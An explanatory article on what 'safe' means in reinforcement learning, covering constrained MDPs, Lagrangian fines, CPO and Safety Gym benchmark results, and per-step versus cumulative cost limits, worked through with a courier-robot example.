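# What "safe" means in reinforcement learning: a taxonomy of safety notions

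## Background: learning from reward, and what a safety requirement must specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent might control a robot or a data centre's cooling, or it might be a language model that a company is fine-tuning. The designer specifies the reward rather than the correct actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward.

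Learning from reward takes harm into account only if the designer includes it in the reward. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard algorithms optimise task performance and don't guarantee safety during training or after deployment. Research on safe reinforcement learning tries to provide that guarantee, but people in the field mean different things by "safe". One engineer may want damage to stay low on average, while another wants a particular accident never to happen. An agent that meets the first requirement can still fail the second, and explaining exactly why requires some terminology.

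### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $r(s, a)$. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives the reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with the probability that $P$ assigns to it. The word "Markov" refers to a condition that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes as an equation:

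$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the full record of states and actions up to step $t$, ending with the current state $s_t$. Given the current state and action, earlier history does not improve the prediction. Where history does matter, the modeller can expand the state to include the relevant part.

Suppose a courier robot makes repeated deliveries and chooses one of three routes each time. The long route earns a reward of 6. A narrow corridor earns 8, but the robot scrapes the wall ten times per trip. A ledge earns 10, but the robot falls off it with probability 0.01. The customer pays for the trip even if the robot falls, so the reward is still 10.

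A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the long way" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between the corridor and the ledge". Running a policy produces a trajectory, one realised sequence of states and actions. If $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is a product:

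$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors. It can decide whether to walk on the ledge, but once it is there, the environment determines the 0.01 probability.

A trajectory that ends in a reset is an episode. Each courier trip is an episode, because the next trip starts from the depot whatever happened. This assumption is convenient but sometimes false. In the model, a robot that fell off the ledge starts the next trip as usual, which a real robot might not be able to do. Other tasks continue without a reset.

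The return is the total reward of one trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor $\gamma$ serves two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends (provided that $\gamma < 1$ and the rewards are bounded), and it gives early rewards more weight than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ with steps of a tenth of a second describes an interaction that lasts about two seconds on average. Courier trips are short and always end, so $\gamma = 1$ is suitable for them.

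Because chance enters at every step, the same policy yields different returns on different runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average, the expected return:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Papers define "return" differently, which can mislead readers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses it for the expected total reward, while *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the total reward from a single run. The second usage is better for discussing safety, because much of the disagreement is about how far a single run should be allowed to deviate from the average.

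### Learning by trial

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known and the problem is small, dynamic programming can compute the best policy before the agent takes any action. Reinforcement learning is for problems where the probabilities and rewards are unknown. The agent then has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, including some that look worse than the best one found so far.

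The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, which takes the action that currently looks best with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random. Every action keeps a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of actions, no matter how badly it has turned out. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three routes, the courier robot still walks the ledge on one trip in thirty, even when the long way looks best. Over 3,000 trips, that makes about a hundred walks along the ledge and, on average, one fall.

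Boltzmann exploration is less crude than ε-greedy because it picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat{R}(s,a)/\eta)$, where $\hat{R}$ is the estimated reward and the temperature $\eta$ sets how random the choice is. Murphy compares the two rules on a choice between two actions. When the estimated rewards are 1 and 9, ε-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ still takes the worse action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration at temperature 1 almost never does. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, Boltzmann exploration takes the worse action 45% of the time.

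That is a sensible way to avoid low rewards, but it does not address harm that the reward leaves out. At temperature 1, a courier that has learned the three payments correctly takes the ledge on about 87% of trips. García and Fernández complain more generally that most exploration methods choose actions without regard to their risk, and that random exploration can damage the agent, the learning system or things around it.

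### What an average leaves out

Suppose the engineers now include harm in the reward, subtracting 1 for each scrape and 100 for each fall. The long way is then worth 6 per trip, the corridor 8 − 10 = −2, and the ledge 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9, so the ledge still has the highest expected return. The robot receives 10 on 99 ledge trips in 100 and −90 on the other. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer a steady 9 per trip to this gamble.

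The algorithm has made no mistake here. García and Fernández call the criterion risk-neutral because it ignores the variance and higher moments of the distribution of returns, and they note that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses. Risk neutrality may be right for a firm with a thousand cheap robots, because the falls come at a steady rate and the firm can budget for them. It is a poor fit when the firm has only one robot or when there are people under the ledge.

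### A separate signal for harm

An engineer could keep raising the penalty for a fall. Above 400, the agent does better by taking the long way than the ledge. But 400 is just the penalty at which the agent starts to behave as the engineer wanted, and it isn't based on anything known about falls. If the reward for taking the ledge goes up, somebody has to find a new penalty.

The reward hypothesis, which Murphy discusses, offers a principled defence of using a single number. It states that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and a designer who knows the maximum acceptable damage may still have no idea what that reward is.

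Most work on safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps a second account. A cost function $c(s, a)$ assigns each step a non-negative number that records how unsafe the step is, and the agent receives it alongside the reward. The cost might simply be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or it might measure damage, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, suggest. Costs add up as rewards do:

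$$C(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)]$$

The discount factor $\gamma_c$ can differ from the one for reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost its own discount factor and threshold, and stress that their theorems require the cost to be non-negative. Under this assumption, careful behaviour later in a trip cannot offset damage done earlier.

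A task can have several costs. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes three drones that relay network traffic. They earn reward for good service and low energy use, and they incur a separate cost for each of four problems: latency above 6 milliseconds, a battery below 15%, two drones too close together, and too much radio interference. An MDP with costs like these and a limit on the expected total of each is a constrained MDP (CMDP), the most common formal setting in the field.

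The courier example needs only one cost function. Each scrape occurs at a separate step and incurs a cost of 1, while a fall incurs a cost of 100 in a single step.

| Route | Pay | What can go wrong | Average cost per trip | Worst cost of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 6 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 8 | ten scrapes, every time | 10 | 10 |
| Ledge | 10 | a fall, with probability 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

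The owner sets a budget of 5 per trip and a limit of 1 per step. The ledge has a tenth of the corridor's average cost, but its worst cost is ten times as high.

### Four questions behind every safety requirement

A cost function and a limit do not fully specify a safety requirement. "Keep the cost below 5" could mean many things, and whoever writes the requirement has to settle four mostly independent questions.

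**How does cost combine over time?** The limit may apply to the total over a trajectory or to every step separately. The choice often depends on the kind of harm. Wear on a gearbox accumulates, so limiting the total makes sense. But Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a motor's torque limit even once can ruin the hardware, which can happen even when the total is low. Limits on single steps can also change during an episode, and Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that varies along a drive. If the total is discounted, later harms count for less. With a discount factor of $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a fall with a cost of 100 that happens 300 steps ahead adds only about 5 to the total. Discounting may be reasonable for income, but it is harder to see why an accident should matter less because it happens late in the trip.

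A safety requirement must specify how it treats chance outcomes. It may limit the mean cost, the probability of a bad trajectory, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, or every possible outcome. Mestres and colleagues write two of these in the same form, $\mathbb{E}[g(\tau)] \le 0$, where $g$ is a function of the whole trajectory. Setting $g(\tau) = C(\tau) - d$, where $C(\tau)$ is the total cost, limits the mean total cost to $d$. If instead $g(\tau) = 1 - \delta - I(\tau)$, where $I(\tau)$ is 1 when the trajectory stays in the safe set throughout and 0 otherwise, the agent must stay safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The two constraints are not equivalent, and a robotics engineer who wants to cap the probability of a collision per episode needs the second.

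A safety requirement must also specify what it assumes about unknown probabilities. So far we have taken the probability of 0.01 as given, but the courier's owner may not know it. Badings and colleagues use two cars to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. The first car reaches a slightly different speed each time the driver presses the accelerator with the same force. This is outcome uncertainty (also called "aleatoric" or "inherent" uncertainty), and the transition probabilities of an MDP describe it. The second car's mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg. This is model uncertainty (also called "epistemic" or "parameter" uncertainty), and weighing the car reduces it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the same distinction with a coin. More flips improve the estimate of the coin's bias, but each flip remains as random as before.

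*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives obstacles that do not move as an example of an entirely reducible danger, since an agent can avoid them once it has learned where they are. The ledge involves both kinds of danger, because the fall is random and the owner has to estimate its probability. A hundred walks without a fall will happen about 37% of the time if the probability is 0.01 and about 13% of the time if it is 0.02, so such a record does little to show which probability is right. More walks would improve the estimate but would also lead to more falls.

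Researchers disagree about how to represent this ignorance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) puts probabilities on both kinds of uncertainty and updates them by Bayes' rule. Badings and colleagues accept this approach when the likelihoods are available, but otherwise see no justification for inventing them and work with the whole set of possible models. The choice changes the computed cost. If the chance of a fall is either 0.01 or 0.03, giving each value equal probability produces an average cost of 2 per trip, while guarding against the worse model produces 3. The best policy for an MDP is often very sensitive to its transition probabilities, so small errors in them can matter a good deal.

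**When does the requirement apply?** A safety requirement may cover only the policy that training ends with, or every policy the agent runs along the way. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment, whereas García and Fernández wrote "and/or" in 2015, which allows either one alone. The courier's falls do no harm in a simulator, but on a real ledge a fall during training matters as much as a later one, and the robot knows least on its early trips. Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications in which researchers demand safety from the first step of learning. Bista warns that with a popular family of methods, which adjust a penalty on cost while the agent learns, the agent can exceed the cost limit until the penalty settles. He therefore lists the cost of a policy separately from "safety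 regret", the excess cost that accumulates during training. Two couriers can finish with the same policy and the same cost per trip even if one fell once during training and the other fell fifty times.

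## Limits on expected total cost

The constrained MDP (CMDP) puts a limit on the average total cost of a trajectory. As an optimisation problem, it is:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

As before, $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the CMDP framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. "Constrained reinforcement learning" usually means solving a CMDP by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities.

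Under the courier's budget of 5 per trip, "always take the ledge" is the optimal policy, because it earns the most reward and has an average cost of only 1. The robot meets the requirement even though it falls about once in 100 trips.

### Solving the problem when the probabilities are known

If the transition probabilities are known and there are finitely many states, a CMDP reduces to a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The trick is to stop treating the policy as the unknown and to work with visitation frequencies instead:

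$$x(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

This is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Expected return is then $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ and expected total cost is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a)$, both of which are linear in $x$. (This assumes one discount factor for reward and cost.) Not every table of non-negative numbers describes a possible policy, because the agent can only act in a state as often as it arrives there:

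$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a')$$

The program maximises the return subject to these equations and the budget. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state.

The courier makes one choice per trip, so its visitation frequencies are the probabilities of the three routes. If the owner tightens the budget to 0.5, the program is to maximise $6x_{\text{long}} + 8x_{\text{corridor}} + 10x_{\text{ledge}}$ while keeping $10x_{\text{corridor}} + x_{\text{ledge}}$ at or below 0.5. The corridor uses up the budget quickly and adds little pay, so the solution leaves it out. The courier takes the ledge on half its trips and the long way on the other half, earning 8 on average and falling about once in 200 trips.

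### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, but the courier example shows that a CMDP may not. With a budget of 0.5, the long way is the only route that complies on its own, and it earns a reward of 6. Choosing the route by a coin toss at the depot raises the expected reward to 8.

The possible visitation frequencies form a many-sided solid, and each corner corresponds to a policy that doesn't randomise. Without a budget, the linear program always has a solution at one of these corners. A budget cuts through the solid and creates new corners partway along its edges. A policy at a new corner mixes the two policies at the ends of that edge, so the best policy within the budget may need to randomise.

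The amount of randomness needed is small. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), report a theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one constraint, one discount factor and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. With $k$ constraints, a mixture of at most $k+1$ non-random policies is enough. Kushwaha and colleagues introduce randomisation to meet several constraints at once, but the courier example shows that a single constraint can require it. If reward and cost have different discount factors, the optimal policy may also have to change over time, randomising up to some step and then taking a fixed action in each state.

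Some engineers will find the coin toss hard to accept as a safety measure, because it makes the robot less likely to walk along the ledge but leaves each walk just as dangerous.

### The multiplier as an adjustable fine

A second way to solve a CMDP turns the budget into a price. The Lagrangian attaches a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the amount by which a policy exceeds its budget:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

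For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, so the multiplier acts as a fine per unit of cost. Under a fine of $\lambda$, the long way is worth 6 to the courier, the ledge $10 - \lambda$ and the corridor $8 - 10\lambda$. The courier always takes the ledge if $\lambda$ is below 4, at an average cost of 1, and always takes the long way if $\lambda$ is above 4. At exactly 4 the two routes tie, so the half-and-half policy is also optimal. A fine of 4 per unit of cost is 400 per fall, the same penalty at which the courier switched routes when harm was part of its reward.

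The right fine is the $\lambda$ for which the best achievable value of $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest. With $d = 0.5$, the courier's best value is $10 - \lambda/2$ up to $\lambda = 4$ and $6 + \lambda/2$ beyond it. The minimum is 8, at $\lambda = 4$, which matches the pay from the linear program. This agreement is called strong duality, and it holds for finite CMDPs in general. The multiplier is also the rate at which average pay rises as the budget increases. Raising $d$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the robot take the ledge on another tenth of its trips and adds 0.4 to its average pay. With a budget of 5, the robot's best policy costs less than the budget, so the multiplier is zero.

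A learning algorithm doesn't know these curves, but it can adjust the fine as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the fine $\lambda$ rises when the measured cost is over budget and falls when it is under. For the courier, the fine settles around 4. Near that value, a tiny change in $\lambda$ switches the best policy from one route to the other, which can make the cost oscillate during training.

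### OpenAI's case for choosing the accident rate

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm on the way. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from task performance and that constraints are a natural way to do it, but they didn't advocate a particular algorithm. Engineers in other fields already write safety requirements as conditions that keep a system away from hazards.

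*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues against a fixed penalty mainly because nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. The paper adds that even a penalty that is right for the finished policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is still learning. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), imagines a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be profitable in spite of the fine. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

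The courier example shows this. A fixed penalty of 450 per fall no longer keeps the robot off the ledge if the customer raises the pay for that route from 10 to 14, because the ledge is then worth 9.5 and the long way only 6. An owner who set a budget of 0.5 instead does not need to change anything. The multiplier rises from 4 to 8, and the robot still falls about once in 200 trips.

The argument is weaker when one cost covers several kinds of harm. A budget of 0.5 allows one fall in 200 trips, but it also allows one scrape every two trips, because the cost function counts a fall as 100 scrapes. Somebody also chose that trade-off by hand. Ray and colleagues have the same issue in their experiments, which combine all the safety requirements into one constraint and assign a cost of 1 to any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever the robot hit. A separate budget for each harm would avoid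 the problem, but the designer would have to choose more numbers.

They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A budget expresses this directly. The argument seems right for wear on a gearbox but doubtful for falls. If two routes earn the same reward, but one leads to a fall in every twentieth trip and the other never does, both are optimal under a budget of 5.

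A more basic objection comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its users intend. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe, so on this view constraints only move the difficulty into writing that function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. They conjecture that learned costs will carry over between tasks better than learned rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Their experiments use hand-written costs, so they don't test the conjecture.

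### Is a constraint more than a well-chosen penalty?

By strong duality, every optimal policy of a finite CMDP is also optimal for an ordinary MDP with the right penalty on cost. But a constraint is not just an automatically tuned penalty, because for some budgets, ordinary reinforcement learning with that penalty can return a policy that exceeds the budget.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty is enough to enforce a budget of zero. The system is deterministic and has a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. The analysis uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An agent outside the kernel may not have failed yet, but it will fail whatever it does. Suppose there is an upper limit $T_f$ on how many steps it can delay that failure. Then there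 is a threshold $p^\star$ such that, for any penalty above it, however large, every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel avoids failure and earns as much as the best safe policy.

The limit on delay matters because of discounting. A penalty that arrives $T_f$ steps after the fatal decision is discounted by a factor of $\gamma^{T_f}$, so the designer has to scale it up to compensate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 steps, the penalty has to be about 194 times larger. If the agent could delay failure indefinitely, no fixed penalty would be guaranteed to deter it.

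The task reward affects the threshold too. Massiani and colleagues simulate a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward is for sitting at the target point, a penalty of 1 is enough. When the satellite earns a reward of 1 per step for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite that can no longer avoid failure can still collect reward as it passes through that height.

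The theorem doesn't cover the courier, whose falls are random, but a similar result holds. If the budget is zero, any penalty above 400 per fall keeps the robot on the long way. This works because the long way carries no risk. If every route carried some risk, no policy could meet a budget of zero. For such cases, Massiani and colleagues suggest bounding the risk instead.

With a positive budget, the equivalence may not hold. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or leave, collect a reward of 1 and fail. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best policy leaves with probability 0.1. That policy is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 10, where every other policy is also optimal, including the one that always leaves. The courier has the same problem at a penalty of 400 per fall. Always taking the ledge has a penalised value of 6, the same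 as tossing the coin, but incurs twice the permitted cost. Duality guarantees that at least one of the optimal policies meets the limit, but a learning algorithm may return one that does not.

A fixed penalty can replace a constraint when the budget is zero and some policy can meet it, but not when the best policy has to randomise, because the right penalty then leaves the agent indifferent between complying and not complying. How far the zero-budget result extends to neural networks is an open question. Massiani and colleagues explain that a network's value estimates for safe and unsafe states are not independent, so a large penalty on failure can also distort the values of safe states. Very large penalties can also hamper exploration.

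### What a satisfied budget allows

The agent maximises the average of $r - \lambda c$, whether the designer or an algorithm sets the fine $\lambda$. It is therefore as risk-neutral about cost as an ordinary agent is about reward, and treats a certain cost of 1 the same as a 1% chance of a cost of 100.

A CMDP therefore limits the cost of a single trajectory only through the average. The courier meets its budget of 0.5 even though each trip on which it falls incurs a cost of 100, which is 200 times the budget. Ray and colleagues use a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps in which each unsafe step costs 1. An agent could meet that budget by being unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or by being unsafe for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of forty and safe in the rest.

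Harm can also cluster across trajectories. In a fleet of 200 courier robots that each make one trip a day, half of them over the ledge, independent slips might cause about one fall a day and very rarely more than four. If slips instead happen only when the ledge is icy, which is one day in 100, and every robot on it falls that day, the fleet has no falls for months and then loses 100 robots in one day. The expected cost per trip is 0.5 in both cases, so both fleets are within budget, but losing 100 robots at once may well bankrupt the second fleet's owner.

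Falls can also cluster by place, depending on how the constraint is worded. Many definitions average the cost over starting states, while *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) requires the constraint to hold from each starting state separately. Suppose half the trips begin at a northern depot, where the ledge gives a reward of 10, and half at a southern depot, where a similar ledge gives 9. The long way gives 6 from both. With an average budget of 0.5, which allows one fall per 200 trips, the optimal plan is to take the ledge on every trip from the north and never from the south. People below the northern ledge then see a fall in one of every 100 trips from that depot, twice the average the budget allows. A limit for each starting state would hold both depots to one in 200.

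### How closely trained policies keep to the budget

All of this assumes that the agent meets its budget. A policy computed with the linear program meets it exactly, but the program requires known probabilities and a manageable number of states. Modern agents use neural networks as policies and estimate their costs from experience, so they satisfy constraints only approximately.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), was an attempt to keep the approximation under control. At each update the algorithm looks for a new policy that is close to the current one, has the highest predicted reward and keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The predictions rely on states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit slightly different ones, so its true cost can exceed the prediction. Kushwaha and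 colleagues give the resulting guarantee:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, an agent that is unsafe at every step forever has a discounted cost of 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy in this case.

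The bound also applies only to the idealised update. The practical algorithm approximates that update, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes its experimental results as approximately satisfying the constraints.

In 2019, OpenAI gave CPO a harder test. Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released with their proposal, has 18 constrained tasks in which a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and with versions of both that adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks at the end of training, with PPO set to 1. "Excess cost" counts only cost above the budget of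 25.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, ignores cost | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO was still well over budget, while the simpler multiplier methods came close to meeting it. This reversed the 2017 paper's finding. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO, on tasks that were probably harder than those in earlier tests. They tuned each algorithm by hand, ran it only three times per task, and left out a learned failure predictor used in the original experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accepts that the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and describes turning to improved multiplier methods as a result. Kushwaha and colleagues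 still credit CPO with keeping agents safe throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

The multiplier methods complied with the cost limit but lost most of their return. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier stayed near its budget but had an average return of zero. An agent can easily be safe by this measure without achieving anything.

More recent results support OpenAI's argument about fixed penalties. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms, not including CPO, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each combination. One algorithm simply subtracted cost from reward. It met the budget on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. PPO with an adjustable multiplier met it on 88%, 100% and 100%, although again with modest rewards. P3O most often had the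 highest reward among the safe algorithms, but it met the budget in only 71% of cases overall, and no algorithm was consistently best.

"Safe" in that comparison means that the average cost over 128 test episodes stayed below 25. This average is informative when costs are small and frequent, as they are on many of these tasks, but much less so when harm is rare and large. A courier that always took the ledge would have an expected cost of 1, twice a budget of 0.5. It would complete 128 test trips without a fall, and so pass the test, about 28% of the time.

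## Limits that must hold at every step

The courier's owner also set a limit of 1 per step, which a budget on average total cost cannot express. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model such limits with the state-wise constrained MDP. It has the same states, actions, rewards and costs as a CMDP, but the requirement applies to each transition separately:

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{at every step } t \text{ of every trajectory that } \pi \text{ can produce}$$

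If there are several costs, each has its own limit $w$. The cost here depends on the next state as well as the action, so the dangerous step on the ledge has a cost of 100 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. The step breaks the limit because a fall is possible. The chance of a fall is 1%, but a chance of one in a million would also break the limit.

Each of the courier's two faster routes satisfies either the per-step limit or the budget, but not both. In the corridor the robot incurs a cost of 1 at ten separate steps, which respects the limit of 1 per step but adds up to twice the budget of 5. On the ledge its average total cost is only 1, well within the budget, but a fall breaks the per-step limit by incurring a cost of 100 in a single step. Neither requirement implies the other, and an owner who wants both has to send the robot the long way for a reward of 6.

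The two constraints are equivalent when the per-step limit and the budget for the average total are both zero. Costs can't be negative, so the total can average zero only if the cost at every step is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to apply ordinary CMDP algorithms to tasks in which any violation is unacceptable.

Some tasks need both cumulative and per-step limits. *MDPO* (2026), a method for training robot hands, places both on the same cost. To fit the per-step limit into an algorithm built for totals, it adds the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and counts only the amount by which each step's cost exceeds it, $\max(c(s_t,a_t) - M_t,\, 0)$. If $M_t$ starts at zero, these amounts add up to the highest cost of the trajectory. In the corridor, the first scrape adds 1 and the other nine add nothing. But an algorithm that limited only the average of this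 sum would still accept the ledge, where the highest cost is 100 on one trip in 100 and 0 on the others, which averages 1.

### Limits on the average cost of a step

Papers also use "instantaneous" and "step-wise" for a weaker requirement, which limits the expected cost at each step. Wachi and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t, a_t)] \le w_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

and list it separately from limits that must hold with probability one. The difference is large for the courier. The dangerous step on the ledge has an expected cost of 1, so the ledge meets a limit of 1 on expected cost, although a fall costs a hundred times that.

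Papers also differ in how they average the cost. Wachi and colleagues average over everything that might have happened by step $t$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, average separately for each state, and Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, average separately for each combination of state and action. Suppose the owner lowers the limit to 0.5 and the courier robot tosses a coin to choose between the ledge and the long way. This satisfies the first version of the limit, because the robot is on the ledge on only half its trips. It violates the other two, because a robot that is already on the ledge faces an expected cost of 1. With a limit of 1, taking the ledge satisfies all three.

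It matters less whether a limit is fixed or changes during an episode. A designer can handle a changing limit by adding time to the state, defining the cost as the agent's excess over the current limit, and requiring that cost to be zero.

### Which requirements have this form

Collision distance is the standard example. Whether a car is too close to another depends only on where they are now, and a driver can't make up for one crash by keeping extra distance for the rest of the day. Zhao and colleagues give another example, a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Torque limits and the maximum single dose of a drug are also limits of this kind.

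Wear, energy use, and exposure to radiation or noise are cumulative. Some quantities need both a limit at each step and a limit on the total, such as a drug with a maximum single dose and a maximum for the whole course of treatment.

It is tempting to treat cumulative limits as soft and per-step limits as hard. Wagner and colleagues come close to this when they class wear and battery use as soft constraints, for which a low expected cost is good enough, and collisions as hard ones. The battery doesn't quite fit. In the example that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give, an electric car must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that uses less than a full battery on average can still strand its driver on a cold night. The limit is cumulative, but it has to hold on every trip. (If the state includes the remaining charge,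 the designer can also write it as a per-step limit, with the charge above zero at every step.)

### The braking car and persistent feasibility

An agent can respect a per-step limit now and already be certain to break it later. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the lorry is 30 metres ahead, the car breaks no limit until it hits the lorry, but no available action can prevent the collision. Even under full braking, it will hit the lorry two seconds later at 10 m/s.

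Control engineers call a planning problem persistently feasible if a planner that can satisfy the constraints now will still be able to do so at every later step. The term comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate such a controller on an emergency braking task. With a horizon of five steps, the controller pursues its objective for too long. By the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can, but it can no longer avoid violating the constraint. A long enough horizon prevents this. The car above would need to plan about four seconds ahead, the time it needs to stop.

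An agent can also fail because its policy is still poor, even where a better policy would have been safe. In the same braking task, Yang and colleagues trained an agent under a constraint that marks the states from which it is too late to brake. After 50 training steps, the policy still entered those states and a violation followed, but after 10,000 steps it avoided them. They therefore distinguish the region in which a particular policy stays safe from the largest region in which any policy could. The region for a particular policy usually starts small and grows during training.

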